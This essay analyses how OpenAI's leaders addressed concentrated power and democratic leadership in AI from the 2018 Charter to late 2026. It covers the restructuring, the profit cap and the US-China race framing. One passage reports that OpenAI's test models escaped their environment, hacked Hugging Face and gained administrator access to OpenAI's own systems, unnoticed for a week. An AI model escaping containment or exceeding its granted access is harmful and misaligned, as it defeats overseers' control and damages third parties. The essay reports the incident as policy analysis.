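# OpenAI's leaders on concentrated power and democratic leadership in AI, 2018 to 2026

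## The 2018 Charter's promise not to concentrate power, and its restatement in 2026

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and now consists of a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and a nonprofit that controls it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped found it, as did the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Musk left in February 2018.

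Since 2018 OpenAI has promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Since 2024 its leaders have also argued that the United States and its allies must keep the lead in AI, which would leave much of the power with one group of countries. Concentration of power here means a few people, companies or governments gaining control that others cannot check or undo.

OpenAI's promise not to concentrate power is in the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. The Charter describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

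That definition is based on work, and so is one explanation of why AGI might concentrate power. Dean Ball gives this explanation in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, where he writes for himself and not the company. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and taxpayers to fund them. Rulers had to bargain with these people because they could refuse to cooperate. If machines can fight, police and administer, and if the state can draw its revenue from data centers instead of wages, rulers no longer need to bargain. People might keep voting and still lose control of government. Ball also worries about business, writing that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy, but his argument applies most strongly to states.

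### What the clause covers

In the Charter, OpenAI commits to using "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that everyone benefits from the technology. Its second commitment, the Charter clause, is to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate ...".

"Any influence we obtain" assumes that OpenAI will have influence and sets no limit on it. The phrase applies to deployment, when a finished system goes into use, and not to who owns the system or who decides to build it. The words "AI or AGI" in the clause on concentrating power suggest that OpenAI's duty does not depend on its influence over AGI. On this reading, the duty has bound OpenAI since 2018, because it controls the deployment of its own present-day models. One could also read "any influence we obtain" as governing the whole sentence, so that the duty grows and shrinks with OpenAI's influence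 over AGI.

"Enabling uses" makes the clause a limit on what OpenAI helps others do. If an army gained decisive power with another company's models, OpenAI would not have broken its commitment. The word "uses" narrows the commitment further, because a company can be powerful by owning the most capable systems and the data centers they run on, without any particular use that a reviewer could forbid. It is also unclear how large a contribution counts as enabling. If a customer could buy a nearly equal model from a competitor, OpenAI could argue that it had enabled nothing because the customer gained little from its model.

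The promise is hard to interpret mostly because of the word "unduly", which implies that some concentration of power is acceptable. The Charter sets no threshold or time limit and names no one to judge. Ball's account of the American founders suggests something closer to a test, which is whether others can still check whoever holds power. Ball writes that the founders wanted to prevent too much concentration of power, not all of it, and set power against power so that no small group could dominate the rest. But Ball was writing about James Madison, eight years after the Charter and without mentioning it, so this is a possible reading of "unduly" and not OpenAI's definition.

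*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a deal of 28 February 2026 under which the US Department of War bought OpenAI's models for the armed forces. A state already holds more force than anyone else in its territory, and such a purchase adds to it. The Charter is compatible with two views of the sale. Defenders can say that the added power is not undue because elections and courts check it. Critics can answer, using Ball's argument, that those checks rest on human cooperation, which automation weakens.

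In his 2024 op-ed, Altman wanted a US-led coalition of like-minded countries to hold the lead in AI. Whether that lead would concentrate power unduly may depend on what it is compared with. It might seem justified compared with a world in which one authoritarian state is ahead, but much less so compared with one in which nobody is far ahead, particularly to the majority of people who live outside the coalition. OpenAI gives those people a claim, because it names no country in the Charter and declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The Charter's clause on concentrating power also doesn't distinguish a temporary lead from a permanent one.

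The clause is hardest to apply to OpenAI itself. "Enabling" is an odd word for one's own conduct, and the clause doesn't limit how much capability or money the company may gather. The closest the Charter comes to such a limit is in its next paragraph, where OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. That promise addresses what insiders might do for private gain, but OpenAI could have no conflicts of interest and still hold more power than anyone else could check.

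### Staying ahead and standing aside

This last case is pressing because the Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the front of AI development, which means gathering money, chips and researchers in one organization. OpenAI holds that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The reasoning is plausible, because a laboratory that has fallen far behind has little influence to use for anyone's benefit.

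Sutskever had already described what leading in AI would take in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wanted OpenAI, which then had 55 staff, to produce the best AI results every year, to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips used to train AI models) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip design. He thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. With the funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". An organization in that position would hold the kind of power the Charter's clause is about, however good its intentions.

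The Charter also limits this pull by committing OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The specifics would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Brockman had expressed the idea behind this commitment in a January 2018 email to Musk, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. The email also includes the phrase "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", which appears almost unchanged in the Charter.

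Under the commitment to stop and assist, OpenAI's lead is a means to an end, and the company would give it up to a competitor in stated circumstances, when it was worth most. No other part of the Charter would require the company to give up so much. It is an incomplete safeguard against concentrated power, though, because OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and the commitment never applies while OpenAI is ahead. Its stated purpose is to avoid a race that leaves no time for safety precautions, and it could even increase concentration. Two leading projects would become one, with OpenAI's staff and chips supporting whoever was already ahead, and the Charter sets no terms for how that project would share power afterwards.

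### Who would control AGI: the arguments of 2017

Worry about a single owner of AI predates OpenAI, and the remedy at that stage was for an organization other than the powerful company to develop it first. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence.

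Two years later the founders had to decide who would run that organization. They had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars and that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise the money. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority equity, full control and the chief executive job. Musk put it a little more mildly in an email that September, writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, and that he would end up with about a quarter of the influence.

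Brockman and Sutskever replied to Musk on 20 September 2017 that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had warned that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship. Brockman and Sutskever shared this fear, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, given that other structures would avoid the possibility. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. They objected even if he meant it, because they thought he might change his mind as the company made progress, and that by then nobody could do much about it.

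In the same email they also expressed doubts about Altman, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

OpenAI published these emails, with redactions, while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so they are one litigant's selection. The same is true of OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which adds that Musk surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Musk's court filing, which OpenAI quotes there, instead stresses that he insisted any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. But the September 2017 letter was written at the time, and it contains the clearest standard in the record, which is to judge a structure by what it would allow its holder to do rather than by what the holder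 intends.

The founders were less wary of states. When Musk forwarded a news article in July 2017 about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI. It would be a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company making AI and hardware, and finally a "Government project", at a date he left as a question mark. He did not name the government or explain what would restrain it.

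A more troubling account of the same period appeared in April 2026 in a New Yorker article on Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* relays the relevant part. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, called it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", since each country might prefer that nobody paid but could not risk being the only one that didn't.

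OpenAI calls this characterization "ridiculous" and says that nobody took such a plan seriously, and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker reported, based on documents it had reviewed, that the "countries plan" was real and popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his description calls for some caution. Both sides accept that discussions took place but disagree about their purpose and seriousness. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in the podcast interview *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, treat the plan as a national security concern. A company that auctioned AGI to governments would also be deciding the balance of power among them, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise to use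 OpenAI's influence "for the benefit of all". We can only guess whether the episode shaped the Charter's wording a year later.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides OpenAI (Altman, 2026). The danger it describes is that power could lie with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. OpenAI would prefer that people hold power in a decentralized way, and it proposes two means to this. The first is broad access, putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The second is to have key decisions about AI made through democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, and not only by AI laboratories.

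The 2026 restatement goes further than the Charter in some ways. Altman promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", without the Charter's qualification "unduly", and he mentions companies, a group that plainly includes OpenAI. But the promise is also weaker. The Charter's commitment to "avoid enabling" certain uses of AI restricts OpenAI's own conduct, so an outsider could in principle catch a breach. A promise to "resist the potential" of a technology only describes an attitude, which a company can hold while selling to almost anyone.

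The April description of the danger leaves out governments, although Ball's argument would put them first. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 8 June, includes them, describing the danger as power in the hands of "a few companies, governments, or individuals". Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that in September Altman named concentration of power as one of two dangers that could derail AI progress, along with losing control of AI systems.

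"Our principles" omits the commitment to stop and assist, as Desmarais noted when comparing the two texts. Altman writes that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This could involve a real slowdown, but Altman names no condition that would trigger it, and collaborating with a rival is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete with it. He also reserves the right to revise the principles and promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why" they change, but he does not mention the missing commitment.

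Press reports presented the April text as a new version of the company's position. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described Altman as rewriting OpenAI's principles, and Desmarais wrote that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months later, with both the clause and the commitment to stop and assist. Its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. When OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda on 3 June, it named the five new principles as the guide to its work and left out the Charter. For at least those two months, the company had two public statements of principle, only one of which included the commitment, and neither had a rule for which prevails. This evidence does not show that OpenAI has withdrawn the commitment, but a rival laboratory would be unwise to rely on it.

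### Access to AI and control of it

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* raises the main objection to the April text, which is that Altman presents only two options, power held by a few companies or power held by the people, and leaves out a varied field of competing providers. If decentralization means that everyone can use AGI, OpenAI can remain the central provider and still present itself as decentralizing power.

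The objection depends on a distinction between access and control. Someone with access can use a system for their own ends. Whoever controls the system sets its price, decides what it will refuse to do, chooses what to build next and can withdraw the service. Altman says OpenAI will "allow as much as we reasonably can" and will relax constraints as evidence accumulates. The company would make both decisions, so it would keep control. He also defends buying huge amounts of computing power and integrating vertically as ways to make AI cheap for everyone. They may well do that, but they also make the provider harder to replace.

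OpenAI can fairly reply that Altman offers access "in addition to" democratic decisions, so he does not treat the two as the same. The June plan goes further and almost directly answers The Decoder by supporting "open ecosystems" and a future in which many people, companies, communities and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". Altman and Pachocki also want an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development. By 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman were crediting commercial competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power".

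This meets the objection as a statement of aims, but the means are much less developed. Neither the April text nor the June plan identifies the democratic process that would take key decisions out of the laboratories' hands, and The Decoder questions how such a process would work while AI companies put millions into political lobbying. The November post proposes that all laboratories accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. OpenAI can point to its pause in training its most capable models in September 2026, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI decided on that pause itself, for safety reasons,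 and could also decide by itself to end it.

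## The 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and beyond" and what became of its safeguards

On 24 February 2023, OpenAI published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared".

Benefits, access and governance can each be shared without the others. For example, a government could tax an AI company and pay every citizen a dividend without letting any of them use the company's systems. Altman gave the most detail about access. He wrote that OpenAI would offer its models to outside developers and release some openly, and he expected "democratized access" to lead to better research and "decentralized power". On governance, he hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on very wide limits within which individuals could freely choose how to use AI. He also hoped for a "global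 conversation" about governing AGI and sharing it fairly, but did not say who would convene it or whose view would prevail if participants disagreed.

### What a decisive lead is

Altman wrote that "grievous harm" to the world could come from a misaligned superintelligence, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, or from "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead". A lead is decisive when its holder can impose its will on everyone else and no one can catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used a similar phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination.

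Technological leads seldom go that far, because rivals copy what works. Altman said AI might be different because AGI could speed up its own progress. Suppose AI systems do the research that produces the next generation. A country six months ahead would then also improve faster than its rivals, so its lead in ability could grow even if it stayed six months ahead.

He did not explain why he mentioned only autocracies. The most likely reason is that a decisive lead removes every outside check on a state, and a democracy would still have courts, elections and a free press to restrain it. But those checks would do little for people in other countries, who can't vote there, and they may weaken at home if Ball is right about automation. The sentence also doesn't mention companies. A company with a decisive lead would have no voters to answer to, so whether OpenAI could safely hold such a lead depended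 on the checks Altman described elsewhere in the essay.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a laboratory could hold a lead for long. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he guessed that OpenAI saw "the good people" as perhaps two years ahead and wanted to keep going at full speed now so that they could spend those two years on safety just before dangerous systems arrived. Alexander replied that DeepMind had once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI had caught up, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had then matched OpenAI's language models within months. If leads vanish this quickly, a careful laboratory can't count on still having one when dangerous systems arrive, and racing only makes them arrive sooner.

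The same evidence makes a decisive lead less likely for anyone, at least while humans do most of the research. But in their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals, and wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

### The nonprofit's control after October 2025

Altman's essay described two existing checks on OpenAI. A nonprofit governed the company and could "override any for-profit interests", even canceling the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it. A cap also limited what investors could earn. He also wanted independent audits, "public consultation for major decisions", and coordination among AGI developers to slow down at critical moments.

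In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It had recently raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to parts of the plan. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Officials elected in two American states were therefore negotiating on everyone's behalf. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

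Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the original plan, compared the three arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025):

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | A minority shareholder's powers | Power to appoint and remove directors, and approval rights over safety and security |
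| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of equity (about $130 billion), plus a warrant for more |

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new company at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, not through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

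The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On other matters, they can also consider those returns. This leaves a serious gap in protection against concentrated power, because a company could gain too much power through lobbying, exclusive contracts or buying up computing capacity without making any decision that looks like a safety matter. OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

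The loss of nonprofit governance over AGI affects even more directly who would control it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialize it. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that the new deal gives Microsoft access through 2032, including to AGI models.

The agreement did give the Charter some legal standing by requiring the company to publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. In September 2026 the Charter was still online and still included the commitment to stop and assist. But OpenAI did not write that commitment into the company's certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding.

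It is harder to judge how much the Foundation uses its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), seeing no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board had tried at least once, dismissing Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Better evidence came in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback.

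Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this testimony in a September review but found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company were also running it. OpenAI had until late October to have a second director sit only on the Foundation's board, and had not yet done so.

### The profit cap

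In 2023, Altman gave two reasons for OpenAI's profit cap. It was meant to keep the company from being tempted to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophically dangerous. It was also meant to share the benefits with society, since profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI has never disclosed the details of the caps it removed, but a hypothetical example shows what changed. Suppose investors and staff could collect about $1 trillion in total before the cap took effect. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules. Under the new rules, its 26% would come to $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. If total payouts stayed below about $1.3 trillion, the nonprofit would do better under the new rules. The exchange therefore gives the nonprofit more in ordinary outcomes but less in extreme ones,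 where a single company has captured much of the economy.

In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published that May, Altman argued that the cap made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many AGI companies. He also argued that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and perhaps trillions, and that OpenAI could raise the money more easily with ordinary shares. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) added that the nonprofit would now have major resources "before AGI arrives", and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on AI resilience.

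The argument about money is strong. A nonprofit with a claim on distant profits can't fund much today, and the Foundation's stake was worth roughly $190 billion after a funding round in March 2026. The argument from competition is weaker. If many companies share the market, none of them may earn enough to reach a high cap, so keeping it would cost investors little. The cap mattered in case one company came to dominate, and OpenAI gave up that protection. Competition also doesn't remove the temptation to release a dangerous system, and may increase it.

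Not For Private Gain raises a related concern about the warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant would give the body that can halt a release a financial reason to prefer speed.

### Audits, consultation and slowing down

The essay promised more detail on independent audits "later this year". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that in September 2026 Altman was still describing independent auditors as an idea that excited OpenAI. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, in a framework written to comply with California and EU law, although its older safety framework included third-party evaluations.

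On 26 August 2026, two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they hacked another company that summer. The investigation, cited by Not For Private Gain, came after the damage, whereas the essay had called for audits before new systems were released.

Public consultation has advanced less. OpenAI says it heard from civic leaders about the restructuring, and it appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's work. But the power to block the deal belonged to the attorneys general, and it came from charity law, not from anything in Altman's essay.

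The obstacle to slowing down is that each laboratory fears losing ground to the others. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged this in a July 2026 petition for a slower pace, which cited "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with the White House. In August OpenAI paused some training of its new Astra models, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI decided on this pause, like the one in September, by itself rather than through the coordination that Altman described in 2023.

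### The two dangers in 2026

In their June 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki broadened the second danger beyond autocracies to include any government, company or individual. They argued that concentrated power "creates fragility", while societies that share power widely recover better from shocks. They admitted that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", so they wanted an international organization able to slow development. An organization strong enough to slow every developer would hold a great deal of power, and they did not say who would control it.

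Altman raised a more general form of this problem in an August podcast interview, which Wheatley (2026) covered in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman said some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". If the danger is extinction, almost any restriction looks justified. The obvious restriction is to let only a few trusted organizations build or use the most capable systems, but those organizations would then hold the power that everyone else had given up. In his May 2025 letter, Altman had recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days also wanted AI only in the hands of a few who could "handle it".

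Wheatley thought the August remarks were aimed at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems. Forkast, a news site, partly supports Altman, pointing out that smaller laboratories, unlike large ones, can't absorb the cost of mandatory testing.

But Altman did not conclude that OpenAI should weaken its safeguards. In a mid-September post, he described a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gains too much control (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He welcomed federal safety requirements and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". About a day later, at a conference in San Francisco, he said that AI companies might gain undue influence over the economy and "push a worldview out on people", and that the world was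 "right to be afraid of this" (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

The reply to his August argument is that weak safeguards can concentrate power too. Forkast observes that when the industry runs its own safety regime, the companies that build the systems also govern them, and nobody outside can hold them to account. An accident could also concentrate power, since a frightened government might take emergency control of AI and be slow to give it back.

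The hacking incident that summer lends this reply some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own internal systems, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. If a company can miss what its own agents are doing, it could also miss an insider using them to seize control. Monitoring that would catch rogue agents would also help catch such an insider, so on this point at least, improving safety does not have to reduce liberty.

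## The 2024 op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?"

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", Altman had given an autocratic regime's lead half a sentence. On 25 July 2024 he devoted a whole op-ed in The Washington Post to it. "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here," he told Axios (2024) the day before. His argument has five steps:

1. Only two futures are possible. Either the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian powers use it to cement and expand their own power. "There is no third option."
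2. Authoritarian governments that took the lead would keep the benefits to themselves, spy on their citizens in new ways and threaten other countries with cyberweapons.
3. The US is ahead, but its continued leadership is "far from guaranteed".
4. A US-led coalition of like-minded countries would open access to the technology. Altman called what it would build "democratic AI".
5. The coalition must therefore form, and keep the lead.

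Altman's conclusion follows only if whoever leads in AI also decides how everyone else lives with it. He did not state or defend this assumption.

Altman called for four measures. Companies and the government should build better defenses against hackers who might steal training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United States should build many more data centers and power plants. It should also adopt "commercial diplomacy", which meant being clear about export controls (government limits on selling chips, models or related technology abroad) and about which chips, data and code other countries' data centers could hold. Lastly, the world should find new ways to agree on norms for AI. Altman suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the internet's naming body, as possible examples to follow.

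### The claim that there is no third option

A two-way choice makes sense if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He called AI a decisive strategic technology and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", according to the summary in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If the first country to build self-improving AI pulls away from everyone else, rivals can't stay in balance, and the only open question is which country will lead.

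But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that AI models are fast becoming interchangeable, and that the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. If this continues, there is a third option, in which several countries and companies have similarly capable AI and none can dictate to the rest. Aschenbrenner could reply that this will stop once AI systems do most AI research, and usage figures from 2025 can't show whether he would be right.

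Altman's two alternatives also leave out the possibility that nobody stays in control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy of racing ahead as a coalition "fundamentally flawed", chiefly because nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the winner of the race could lose everything too. In 2023, Altman had named both misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic lead as dangers.

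Altman's fourth measure is also in tension with the two-way choice. He wrote that setting global norms would require continuing dialogue with China and a role for the global south. This is consistent with "no third option" if he meant who leads, not who takes part. China could then help write the rules without leading. OpenAI's later position fits this reading. In May 2026 it backed a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

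But if China joined such a body and followed its rules, the result would be a negotiated arrangement between rivals, which is neither of the futures in the op-ed. Many critics of the race framing want such an arrangement, and they say talk of winning makes it harder to reach. Transformer reports that at a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the new US AI Action Plan, whose first line describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

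### What authoritarian governments would do with a lead

Altman's two predictions about authoritarian governments have fared differently. He expected these governments to "keep a close hold" on AI's scientific, health and educational benefits, but China has so far done nearly the opposite. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. According to Asia Society, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

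The best defense of Altman here is that China is not in the lead. Ball argued in July 2026 that Chinese laboratories give their models away because they are behind and few people would pay for the models. If China took the lead, its laboratories might well stop giving them away, though nobody can test this while they are behind.

His other prediction, that such governments would use AI to entrench their rule, is much harder to dismiss. Dario Amodei put it most sharply in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, which said the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" and given only to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The models that Chinese companies publish give no evidence about a secret one. Transformer counters that China's main AI plan focuses on the economy and never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as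 a state-led AGI project would require. This is a good reason to doubt that China is racing for AGI, but it is less reassuring about repression, because a government can watch its citizens with much weaker systems.

### How large the American lead is

Every frontier model on the research group Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

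Estimates of the US lead over China in 2026 vary with the method. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a US government agency tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. This measures the national gap only indirectly, although Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models. Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured performance instead of time, put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

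On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claimed was comparable to the best American models. Ball, who works for a competitor, found it roughly equal in coding to the best public models of the first quarter of the year, which would put it four to six months behind. In September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) still described China as closing the gap. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman told Politico in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. However, he can't see Chinese laboratories' unreleased models. For late 2026, the public evidence supports at most an American lead of roughly four to eight months in released models.

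Altman was right that America's lead in AI was insecure, but critics have reason to distrust him. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Even if the 2024 warning also served OpenAI's interests, it has held up much better than the 2017 one.

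A short lead poses a different problem for the op-ed, because the coalition would have only months to use its advantage. It also matters whether the lead belongs to the whole coalition or to the United States alone. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Japanese models, as well as Chinese ones, had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. Japan is an American ally, so its progress strengthens the coalition but shrinks the United States' lead within it.

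### Spreading the technology and keeping the lead

The most natural way to reconcile these two aims is to spread the use of AI while restricting access to the means of making it. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, none of whom needs OpenAI's weights or chips to use it. Altman also thought openness helped produce the lead, because the American political system had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics".

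The drawback of such an arrangement is that allies would have broad access to AI but little control over it, and a country that only rents AI can lose it suddenly. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

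Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody can recall them once they are released, which also makes a lead harder to hold. OpenAI wavered over them in July 2026. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, Ball called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" but wrote that he might accept the open release of models at that level of risk. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as wary of open models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging the government not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI was not among the first signatories but signed after Altman backed the letter on X, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) judged that Altman was trying to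 "occupy both sides of the divide".

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied wanting a ban on open models and agreed that harmless ones were a public good. He wanted the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He reasoned that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake the US, and that distillation lets it partly get around that limit.

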